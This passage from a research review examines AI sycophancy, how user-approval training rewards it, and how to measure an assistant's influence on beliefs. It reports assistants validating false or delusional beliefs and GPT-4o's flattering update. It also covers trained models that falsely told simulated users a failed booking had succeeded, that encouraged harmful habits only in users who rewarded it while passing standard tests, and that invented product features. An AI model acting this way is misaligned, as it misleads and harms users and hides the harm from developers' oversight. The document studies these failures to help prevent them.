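*AI Watchdog* cites an analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrustful in general. But most of the evidence on inoculation comes from fixed material such as posts and videos, not from conversations that mix helpful and manipulative messages. To test whether live labels have the same effect, researchers could attach them to both an honest chatbot and a manipulative one. If people resisted both equally, the labels would be making them distrust advice rather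 than helping them recognize manipulation.

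## Records of assistants in everyday use

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes, and the researchers usually chose the topic. Companies that run assistants have records of people asking about their own marriages, illnesses and jobs, sometimes over hundreds of messages. These records include what the assistant wrote and how the user responded, but they have no comparison group and rarely include any rating of the user's beliefs, so researchers can't use them to measure the assistant's influence. The records can still show whether users approve less of an assistant when it misleads them.

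### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones. The users' words in these summaries are therefore illustrative rather than exact.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her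 position. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
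| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

The ratings for beliefs are the most relevant to whether people notice an influence, because they describe what the assistant did. The other two mostly describe what the user did, and someone who asks for a complete script for breaking up with her boyfriend knows that she asked for it.

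Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

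These figures are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level severity scale in over 95 percent of cases, but this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

When an assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by validating what the user already thought. It rarely invented facts. Most users sought the validation and built on it, and few tested whether it was true. The beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, such as whether a former boyfriend was secretly in love with the user, and such beliefs are hard to check.

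Sharma and colleagues also searched the conversations for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of them, users seemed to have adopted a false belief; some thanked the assistant for revealing a conspiracy, for example. In 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant drafted, then returned to say it didn't sound like them.

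The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following an assistant's advice never go back to tell it. But the rate for beliefs could also overestimate the assistant's influence. Many of these users arrived with a suspicion and asked the assistant to confirm it. Some would have become convinced anyway, and without a comparison group no one can tell how many.

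### Ratings before and after regret

To find out what users thought of these conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across the whole sample.

| Conversations with | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
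|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not her own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Well below average |

The researchers reason that if users had noticed and disliked the potential for distortion, they would have rated these conversations lower. They take the high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs as a sign that people can be misled without realizing it.

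The way the researchers identified these cases partly explains why users appear to approve of an assistant until they discover the harm and then rate it lower. They often recognized distorted actions and value judgements by the user's regret, and someone who has just told an assistant that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Some of the signs of a false belief were expressions of gratitude, so that group probably included an unusual number of satisfied users. The ratings therefore can't show how often people who are misled come to regret it.

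The above-average ratings users gave to conversations with *potential* distortion of beliefs are more informative, because that classification depends mainly on what the assistant wrote. The pattern also held across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal advice more generously than faulty code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

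Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The assistant may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

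### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company misreading its users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

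During training, OpenAI scores its models' answers with several reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

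Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
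- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but did not explicitly report sycophancy.

Despite the experts' unease, OpenAI released the update because the users approved of it. It later called this the wrong decision.

Unlike conversation records, an A/B test includes a comparison group. If OpenAI had also asked both groups about their beliefs, such as how sure they were of a plan they had discussed, it could have estimated how the update influenced those beliefs. But its A/B tests measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which show whether people like a model, not how it affects their beliefs.

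The problem became apparent within days. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

Some users therefore seem to have noticed a change that the A/B test had not detected, though most may not have. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints, enough to alert the company. At the same rate, a test with a few thousand users would probably have produced none. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. They might have missed the same change if it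 had happened gradually over a year.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and let some users try models early. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up ratings, but in the first it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people discover later that advice was bad, but less when they never find out, since they may still be satisfied a year later.

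### What users write about sycophancy

By the second half of 2025, many people were discussing sycophancy in public. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December of that year. The researchers paraphrased the users' comments to protect their identities.

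Some users recognized sycophancy from stock phrases, such as praise for a "beautiful" technical question. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. People also asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed to suit them, or checked the answer against other models, books and web searches.

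These methods can show that an assistant tends to agree with users, but not whether it has changed a user's mind. The founder learned that ChatGPT would praise a bad idea, but he would still have to work out which of his earlier plans he had kept because of its praise.

Users can also misremember earlier versions when they compare them with later ones. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that later versions, after May, became too agreeable. But OpenAI reported that it released a highly sycophantic version in late April and withdrew it within days. The user may have meant an earlier April version, or may have misremembered.

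Users countered sycophancy in several ways. Many gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge them, and some asked it what they had overlooked. One recommended neutral questions, such as asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of asking whether they are an allergen because you felt ill after eating one. This could help even someone who can't tell when an assistant is agreeing with her, because it gives the assistant less to agree with. Another user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the content, which would remove the flattery but not any one-sided facts.

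Several of the comments the researchers chose to illustrate the harm were about other people. One commenter said that ChatGPT had deluded people into thinking they were geniuses, and another said that it encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends. This resembles the third-person effect, although a few selected comments can't show how common the effect is, and the commenters may have been right about the people they described. Some people described harm to themselves. One user with anxiety said that ChatGPT kept supplying illness statistics that made the anxiety worse.

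Another user became confident in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then lost that confidence when many people began saying that ChatGPT was designed to please. This person seems to have recognized the influence because of a public discussion, not by looking inward. Someone who used the same assistant but never came across that discussion might still be confident.

People who never notice sycophancy have nothing to post. In the invented cases below, an assistant has influenced 100,000 people.

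| Invented case | People who notice | Share of those who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most notice, but few post | 80,000 | 1 in 800 | 100 |
| Few notice, but many post | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

A researcher who collected the posts would find the same 100 in both cases, all from people who had noticed. Collecting more posts wouldn't help, because the missing information is about people who don't post. Some posts may also be mistaken, since an assistant can agree with someone because she is right. The forum's users are probably not typical either. The researchers note that Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than people in general.

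### Delusional beliefs and insight

The most serious reports concern people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Individual cases can't establish that the chatbot caused the delusion, because people also develop delusions without chatbots, and someone who is becoming ill may start using a chatbot more often. These cases also don't generalize to ordinary users, because people with delusions often have little insight into their condition, whatever caused it. A narrower question is what people recognize during such an episode and afterwards.

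In one group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". The study's classifications are not medical diagnoses. These users repeatedly asked questions like "am I crazy?", so they seem to have had some doubts. But they took those doubts to the assistant that was strengthening their belief, and treated its reassurance as further evidence. The ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' model was in a similar position, since she had to judge the chatbot's reliability from its own replies.

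Consulting a second chatbot may not help. In another group of conversations, users believed they were divine or cosmic beings and often cited other AI systems' responses as support. Reddit users recommended comparing different models to catch sycophancy, but this works only if the other model is less inclined to agree or the user asks it a more neutral question.

Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the recorded conversation, even though some had already lost money or damaged relationships. Regret was more common among users who had sent messages the assistant wrote. This may be because a bad message can quickly bring an angry reply or a rejection, while someone who believes in a secret surveillance operation can interpret almost any event as part of it.

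The records stop when the user leaves, so they miss anyone who recovered later and never mentioned it to Claude. Case reports written after an episode can include a recovery, but they cover only people whose difficulties someone else noticed. A recovered person's account may also include explanations from relatives or doctors, so it could show that she now recognizes the chatbot's part in what happened, but not that she would have recognized it by herself.

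### What companies now report

By 2026, Anthropic was testing its models for sycophancy before release, without relying on users to notice it. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes about 4,100 test sessions in which one model created situations and played the users. A second model scored the responses for dozens of traits, including sycophancy and a more extreme form, "encouragement of user delusion". Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

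It was also less warm than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In June, Anthropic had reported a similar combination for Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but had slightly more of this discouraging tone. Users might therefore rate a model lower even though it had become less sycophantic, as they did with the most accurate chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

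These tests measure the assistant's behaviour, not its effect on people, since a simulated user has no beliefs to change. The model that scored the responses was a version of Claude, so it may have missed kinds of agreement that Claude models tend not to recognize. The scores also average over many situations that have nothing to do with sycophancy. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so they can't show how often real users encounter sycophancy.

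Companies can also build tests from real complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on hallucinations, or invented information, in cases that users had flagged. Complaints are a good source of errors that people can recognize, such as a wrong date or a book that doesn't exist, but they are less useful for finding sycophancy, which users often miss.

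## What models learn when they are trained on user approval

Users who don't notice that an assistant has misled them won't complain, and training the assistant on their approval can make the problem worse.

### How an unnoticed influence becomes a reward

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training an assistant with a reward model. The reward model learns which answers people liked but not why.

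In an invented example, many users ask an assistant about plans that have a serious flaw. Half are sure their plan is sound, and half have doubts. An accurate answer that points out the flaw gets approval from 70 percent of users. An agreeable answer that praises the plan gets approval from 80 percent of the sure users but only 40 percent of the doubters. If the praise changed nobody's mind, 60 percent of all users would approve of the agreeable answer, which is less than the accurate answer's 70 percent.

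But suppose the praise reassures three in five of the doubters before they rate the answer, so that 80 percent of users are sure of their plan and 20 percent still have doubts. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 percent, and the agreeable answer gets the higher rate. Every rating is honest, because a reassured user thinks she is approving of good advice. To correct her rating, she would have to know how she would have judged the answer if it hadn't reassured her.

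Training can magnify even a two-point lead. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealized form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β is how strongly the training favours high scores. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of approval, the agreeable answer scores 0.94 and the accurate one 0.85, a gap of about 0.1. The table shows how often an assistant would give the agreeable answer after training if it gave each answer half the time beforehand.

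| Strength of training (β) | If the praise reassures doubters | If the praise changes nobody's mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 1% |
| 30 | 95% | almost 0% |

Training on user approval makes the agreeable answer the usual one because of an effect on users that they didn't notice. Without that effect, the same training would have nearly eliminated the agreeable answer.

The analysis also shows what can limit the damage. If the assistant almost never gives the agreeable answer before training, training has little to magnify. Strong objections also count for more than mild preferences. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers to one question. In each of the first nine pairs, they choose the agreeable answer 55 percent of the time. In the tenth, the correction is so clear that they choose the agreeable answer only 10 percent of the time. The log odds are about 0.2 for each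 of the first nine pairs and −2.2 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative, and gentle training would favour correction.

### Why more ratings don't solve the problem

More ratings average out random errors, such as taps on the wrong button. In the invented example, chance would typically move each approval rate by about 4.5 points with 100 ratings of each answer, but by only about half a point with 10,000. The developer could then correctly be confident that users preferred the agreeable answer, but might wrongly conclude that it was better advice. The problem remains even in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which assumes unlimited ratings.

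Errors in user ratings are harder to correct when the assistant causes them, because they change as the assistant changes. If raters always scored long answers five points too high, a developer could measure this consistent error once and subtract it. But if a later version of the assistant learned to reassure every user who had doubts, its approval rate would rise from 72 to 80 percent even if its advice were no better, and a correction based on the earlier version would be too small.

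Raters may also favour agreement without being influenced, because they find it kinder or already share the user's mistake. For the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions than when someone else rates them.

Researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user with those of 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. When the researchers repeatedly generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

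### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe how the answers differed in 15,000 pairs that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

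The researchers then used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. This was a severe test because the researchers had picked each endorsing answer from 4,096 attempts. Some forms of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was trained with this reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that training began.

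Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried and failed to make a booking. Simulated users tended to rate it lower when it admitted the failure. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, which they could not check.

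In another setting, users talked about harmful habits, and the researchers made only 2 percent of them reward the assistant for encouraging these habits. The assistant learned to recognize those users and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss harm to so few people.

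These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would respond. The results show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, the share of the models' answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted also rose, by 24.1 points in one version of the story task and 18.3 points in the programming task.

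However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the reward model for the story task was never given the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model that answered the questions was given stories cut so short that it lacked the information it needed in about 87 percent of cases.

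When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training with a reward model based on general human preferences raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

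The corrected experiment suggests that approval is a much better guide to truth when the rater can check the answer. Hiding the stories was a flaw in a reading test, but people who ask for advice often can't check the answer either. For example, a user who rates an assistant's theory about why her friend stopped calling can't look up the friend's reasons.

### What later studies found

Users often rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers who asked a chatbot which product to buy and rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. That value eventually became negative, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had begun to claim that products had features they lacked.

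The researchers then had the simulated customers rate the chatbot only after learning what they had bought. Training on these later ratings increased both satisfaction and the value of the purchases. Language models played the customers in training, but delayed ratings also did better in a study with real participants. This approach works best when a bad result eventually becomes obvious, as it does with a television that has the wrong resolution.

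In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a test at Meta of chatbots trained on real users' approval. They trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji, then trained versions of a chatbot with different weights on that model's score. They compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts for each.

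| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. The number of hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart before the increase, so a 28 percent rise means about one more heart for every 3,600 messages. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly show how much less useful people would have found the answers.

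Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or changes in users' beliefs. But they noticed that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on its score alone would have done little to protect accuracy. Needless goodbyes are easy to find by searching for the word "bye", but a slightly greater tendency to agree with users could be much harder to spot.

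More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than many researchers had assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections. In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

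The collections differed sharply when users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, the less agreeable answer was ahead by 2.3 points. The large advantage in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture that people are worse at rating answers to their own questions. But the collections also differ in their instructions, questions and participants, any of which could explain the gap.

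Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, some of which told the judge to reward validation. A small model trained to satisfy such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

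Sycophancy also has sources other than user approval. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training. The training datasets most strongly associated with the models' internal representation of sycophancy all came from an earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those examples caused the behaviour. Some sycophancy depends on what the assistant knows about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

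### Preferring a text that misstates one's opinion

Approval can mislead developers even when people know about an effect and say they don't want it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model wrote its own version of each paragraph, based on the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their finished paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and about half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better.

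Over 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and the writers of those versions 7.8 points more confident and about 4.5 points more extreme. Writers welcomed the idea of AI making their writing clearer, but most did not want it to make their political views seem more extreme.

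The researchers next took a new group of 669 writers and warned some of them about such effects, including that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the preference is probably not due to ignorance of the possible distortions. But a writer could believe the warning and still think her own paragraph was an exception, since nobody showed her how readers had rated it. She might also accept seeming a little more extreme in return for clearer prose.

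In a third study, the team tried to remove the distortion. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not work. They then trained reward models on the readers' ratings and used them to choose, from several AI-written versions, the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's text to their own in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The chosen versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear, which probably explains why writers preferred them less often.

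A developer who trained on the writers' preferences would therefore have reason to bring the exaggeration back. The study measured how the writers appeared to others, so their own views may not have changed. But they had approved of text that misrepresented their opinions, a subject they knew well.

### What approval can still tell developers

One way companies can limit these problems is to combine several signals. Meta trained its chatbot for helpfulness and safety as well as hearts, and the moderate version gained hearts with only a small loss in helpfulness. In the invented example, a second signal with equal weight would cancel the agreeable answer's lead if the accurate answer scored 0.1 higher on it. But that signal would have to come from a source that the praise doesn't influence in the same way, because a second group of reassured users would only add to the lead. Signals can also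 interfere with one another, as OpenAI's early account of the GPT-4o update suggests.

Trained raters offer another protection. They have no personal stake in whether a stranger's plan is good, so praise for the plan is less likely to reassure them. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to their weaknesses as it can to a user's. But raters may lack the time or knowledge to find a mistake, or may not know what the user needs. Han and colleagues turned to users' reactions partly because expert annotators' priorities can differ from users'.

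Approval also partly reflects usefulness. Users can often tell whether a program runs or a translation makes sense, and they have good reason to reward answers that work. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model built from ordinary people's preferences greatly improved accuracy, even though it wasn't trained specifically to recognize correct answers about the stories.

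Return visits are harder to interpret. At Meta, users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. Useful answers would produce this pattern, but flattering ones could too, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to an adviser that had taken their side.

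## Oversight that does not depend on users' accounts of themselves

Companies and regulators rely on users in several ways to find out whether an assistant is misleading people. Each assumes that users can notice a slant, notice a change in their own views, or trace that change to the assistant.

| Safeguard | What users must do for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Notice the slant, or notice that the answer has changed their opinion for the worse, before they rate it |
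| Complaints | Notice a slant or a change, and trace any harm to the assistant |
| Surveys asking "did it influence you?" | Notice the change and trace it to the assistant |
| Consent after a disclosure | Notice the slant when it appears, and correct for it |
| Human review | Notice the slant in the assistant's work before approving it |

Human review requires a person to approve an AI system's suggestions before they take effect. For example, a manager might read an assistant's summaries of job applicants before deciding whom to interview. If the summaries have persuaded her that the wrong applicant is the strongest, she will sincerely approve a bad shortlist.

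Some of these safeguards could work better with better questions. Others could give way to methods that don't require users to notice anything.

### How to ask about influence

Pollsters often ask people directly how something changed their minds. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. To answer one, a person has to work out her present opinion, what it would otherwise have been, and the difference between them, all at once. In the counterfactual format, which the researchers offer as an alternative, people give the two opinions separately.

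Even this more accurate format can leave large errors. When Republicans gave both opinions of the state legislator accused of sexual misconduct, their answers implied that the accusation had lowered their opinion of him by 1.07 points, about half the drop found in the experiment. Democrats' answers implied a drop of 0.49 points, while the experiment found almost none. The *Errata* to the article correct its claim that the Democrats' figure was not reliably different from zero. But the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, so the Democrats may have been right.

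The exact wording matters for assistants too. A sample question in the *counterfactual format* asks how confident people are in the vaccines, then how they would have answered before the announcement of a pause in the vaccination campaign. If a company asked users what they would have said before a conversation, the answers would depend on their memory and would not account for any change that would have happened anyway. A better question would be, "What would you think now if you had spent those ten minutes considering the question without the assistant?"

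People can also misjudge what would change their minds. A large 2024 survey asked Americans how they would vote if Donald Trump were convicted of falsifying business records and how they would vote if he were acquitted. About 10 percent of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he were acquitted. After he was convicted, about 60 percent of his earlier supporters said the verdict had made them much more likely to vote for him. But interviews with the same people before and after the verdict showed almost no change in support. Many of those who had called their support conditional were already becoming less supportive before the verdict, which had no detectable further effect on them. They seem to have used the question to express how weak their support was.

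Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2024), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, describe a similar problem with direct questions about Trump's federal indictment for allegedly mishandling classified documents. Republicans said the indictment increased their support for him, and Democrats said the opposite. An assistant's fans and critics might likewise answer a question about its influence by saying how much they like the assistant.

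### Judging which message is more persuasive

Researchers sometimes ask people how persuasive a message is instead of asking whether it changed their minds. Campaign designers use such ratings to choose between advertisements, and some experiments on AI have used them in place of measured changes in opinion. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) used such ratings for 2 of their 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. They warn that the ratings may overstate how much messages persuade people.

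Some evidence supports these ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports a correlation of 0.41, across 40 results, between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But this doesn't show that the ratings identify the more effective message. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages and found that the one people rated as more persuasive was more effective in 58 percent of pairs, which was not reliably better than chance.

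These results are compatible, because there can be a correlation across people even when the messages are ranked wrongly. In the invented example below, three people read each message.

| Invented message | Readers' ratings of its persuasiveness | Shifts in the same readers' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) |
| B | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) |

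Readers who gave higher ratings generally shifted more, and the correlation across all six is 0.66. But a designer who went by the average ratings would choose A, which is less persuasive.

The 58 percent figure may slightly understate the ratings' accuracy. If two messages are almost equally effective, chance can decide which does better in an experiment, so even perfect judges would often seem wrong. Reports may be more useful when the versions differ greatly, as in the petition experiments, where average reported learning tracked average changes in opinion.

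Asking people for their opinions or plans after each message is a better test. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Developers could therefore learn a lot about which version of an assistant is more influential by measuring users' beliefs, without asking them to judge the influence.

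### Belief ratings with a held-out group

A company or an outside evaluator could measure an assistant's influence on beliefs by having people rate their agreement with statements before and after using it, then comparing the changes with those in a randomly chosen group that doesn't use it. The comparison group could use an older version, a version designed to be balanced, or no assistant.

The choice of statements limits what the experiment can find. Shen and colleagues wrote their statements to match each chatbot's hidden aim. For example, people who asked about the usefulness of mental health apps rated the claim that paid tools are generally more effective than free practices. A company looking for unintended influence would have to guess which beliefs to ask about.

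The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 21 × (s ÷ e)²

where e is the smallest influence the company wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of people's changes. The 21 comes from requiring a 90 percent chance of detecting that influence, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose the company wants to detect an influence of 2 points out of 100, and people's changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. It needs 21 × (15 ÷ 2)², or about 1,180 people in each group. To detect an influence of 1 point, it would need four times as many.

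The company could leave out the first rating, in case giving one makes people feel committed to it. It would then have to compare final opinions, which vary more than changes in opinion do. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the company would need about 3,280 people in each group.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such a test would cost. To study the effects of personalization, the researchers had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. They aimed for 380 people in each of three groups, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. This is more than the 233 given by the formula above because they planned for a stricter statistical threshold. Participants earned 20 dollars an hour, and sessions took 26 minutes on average. At those rates, a single-session test with 1,180 people in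 each of two groups would cost about 20,000 dollars in pay, which a large AI company could easily afford for every major release.

Testing real customers avoids that expense but creates other problems. If only one in 20 answers both surveys, the company has to invite about 24,000 people for each group. Users of a flattering version may also be more likely to stay and answer the second survey, which would make the two groups no longer comparable. The company would therefore also need to follow up with people who had stopped using the assistant.

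Tests for sycophancy can also mislead, because an assistant that agrees with everyone can push people in opposite directions. If half the participants support a car ban and half oppose it, the assistant could strengthen both views.

| Invented result | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both groups | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| After, assistant users | 76 | 24 | 50 |
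| After, held-out group | 69 | 31 | 50 |

The assistant's users moved 6 points further towards the side they started on, while the held-out group moved 1 point back towards the middle. Measured in that direction, the assistant's influence is 7 points, although the overall averages show none.

Comparison with a held-out group can reveal a missing objection, as in the case of the woman who stays at 70, only if that group uses an assistant that raises the objection.

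### Asking again later

A company can also wait to ask people about advice until they have seen how it worked out. In the shopping simulations by Liang and colleagues, training on ratings given after the purchase improved both satisfaction and the value of what customers bought.

If even a few users discover a mistake, a different answer can get the most approval. In the invented example of users with flawed plans, 72 percent approved of praise and 70 percent approved of an accurate answer. Suppose the company asks again six months later, and only 20 percent of the users who have discovered the flaw still approve of the praise, while approval of the accurate answer stays at 70 percent. The praise loses its lead once about 4 percent of users have discovered the flaw, because 2 ÷ (72 − 20) is about 0.04.

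However, the users who lost the most may have stopped using the assistant and so never receive the second survey. And almost nobody may find out that advice about a quarrel was bad.

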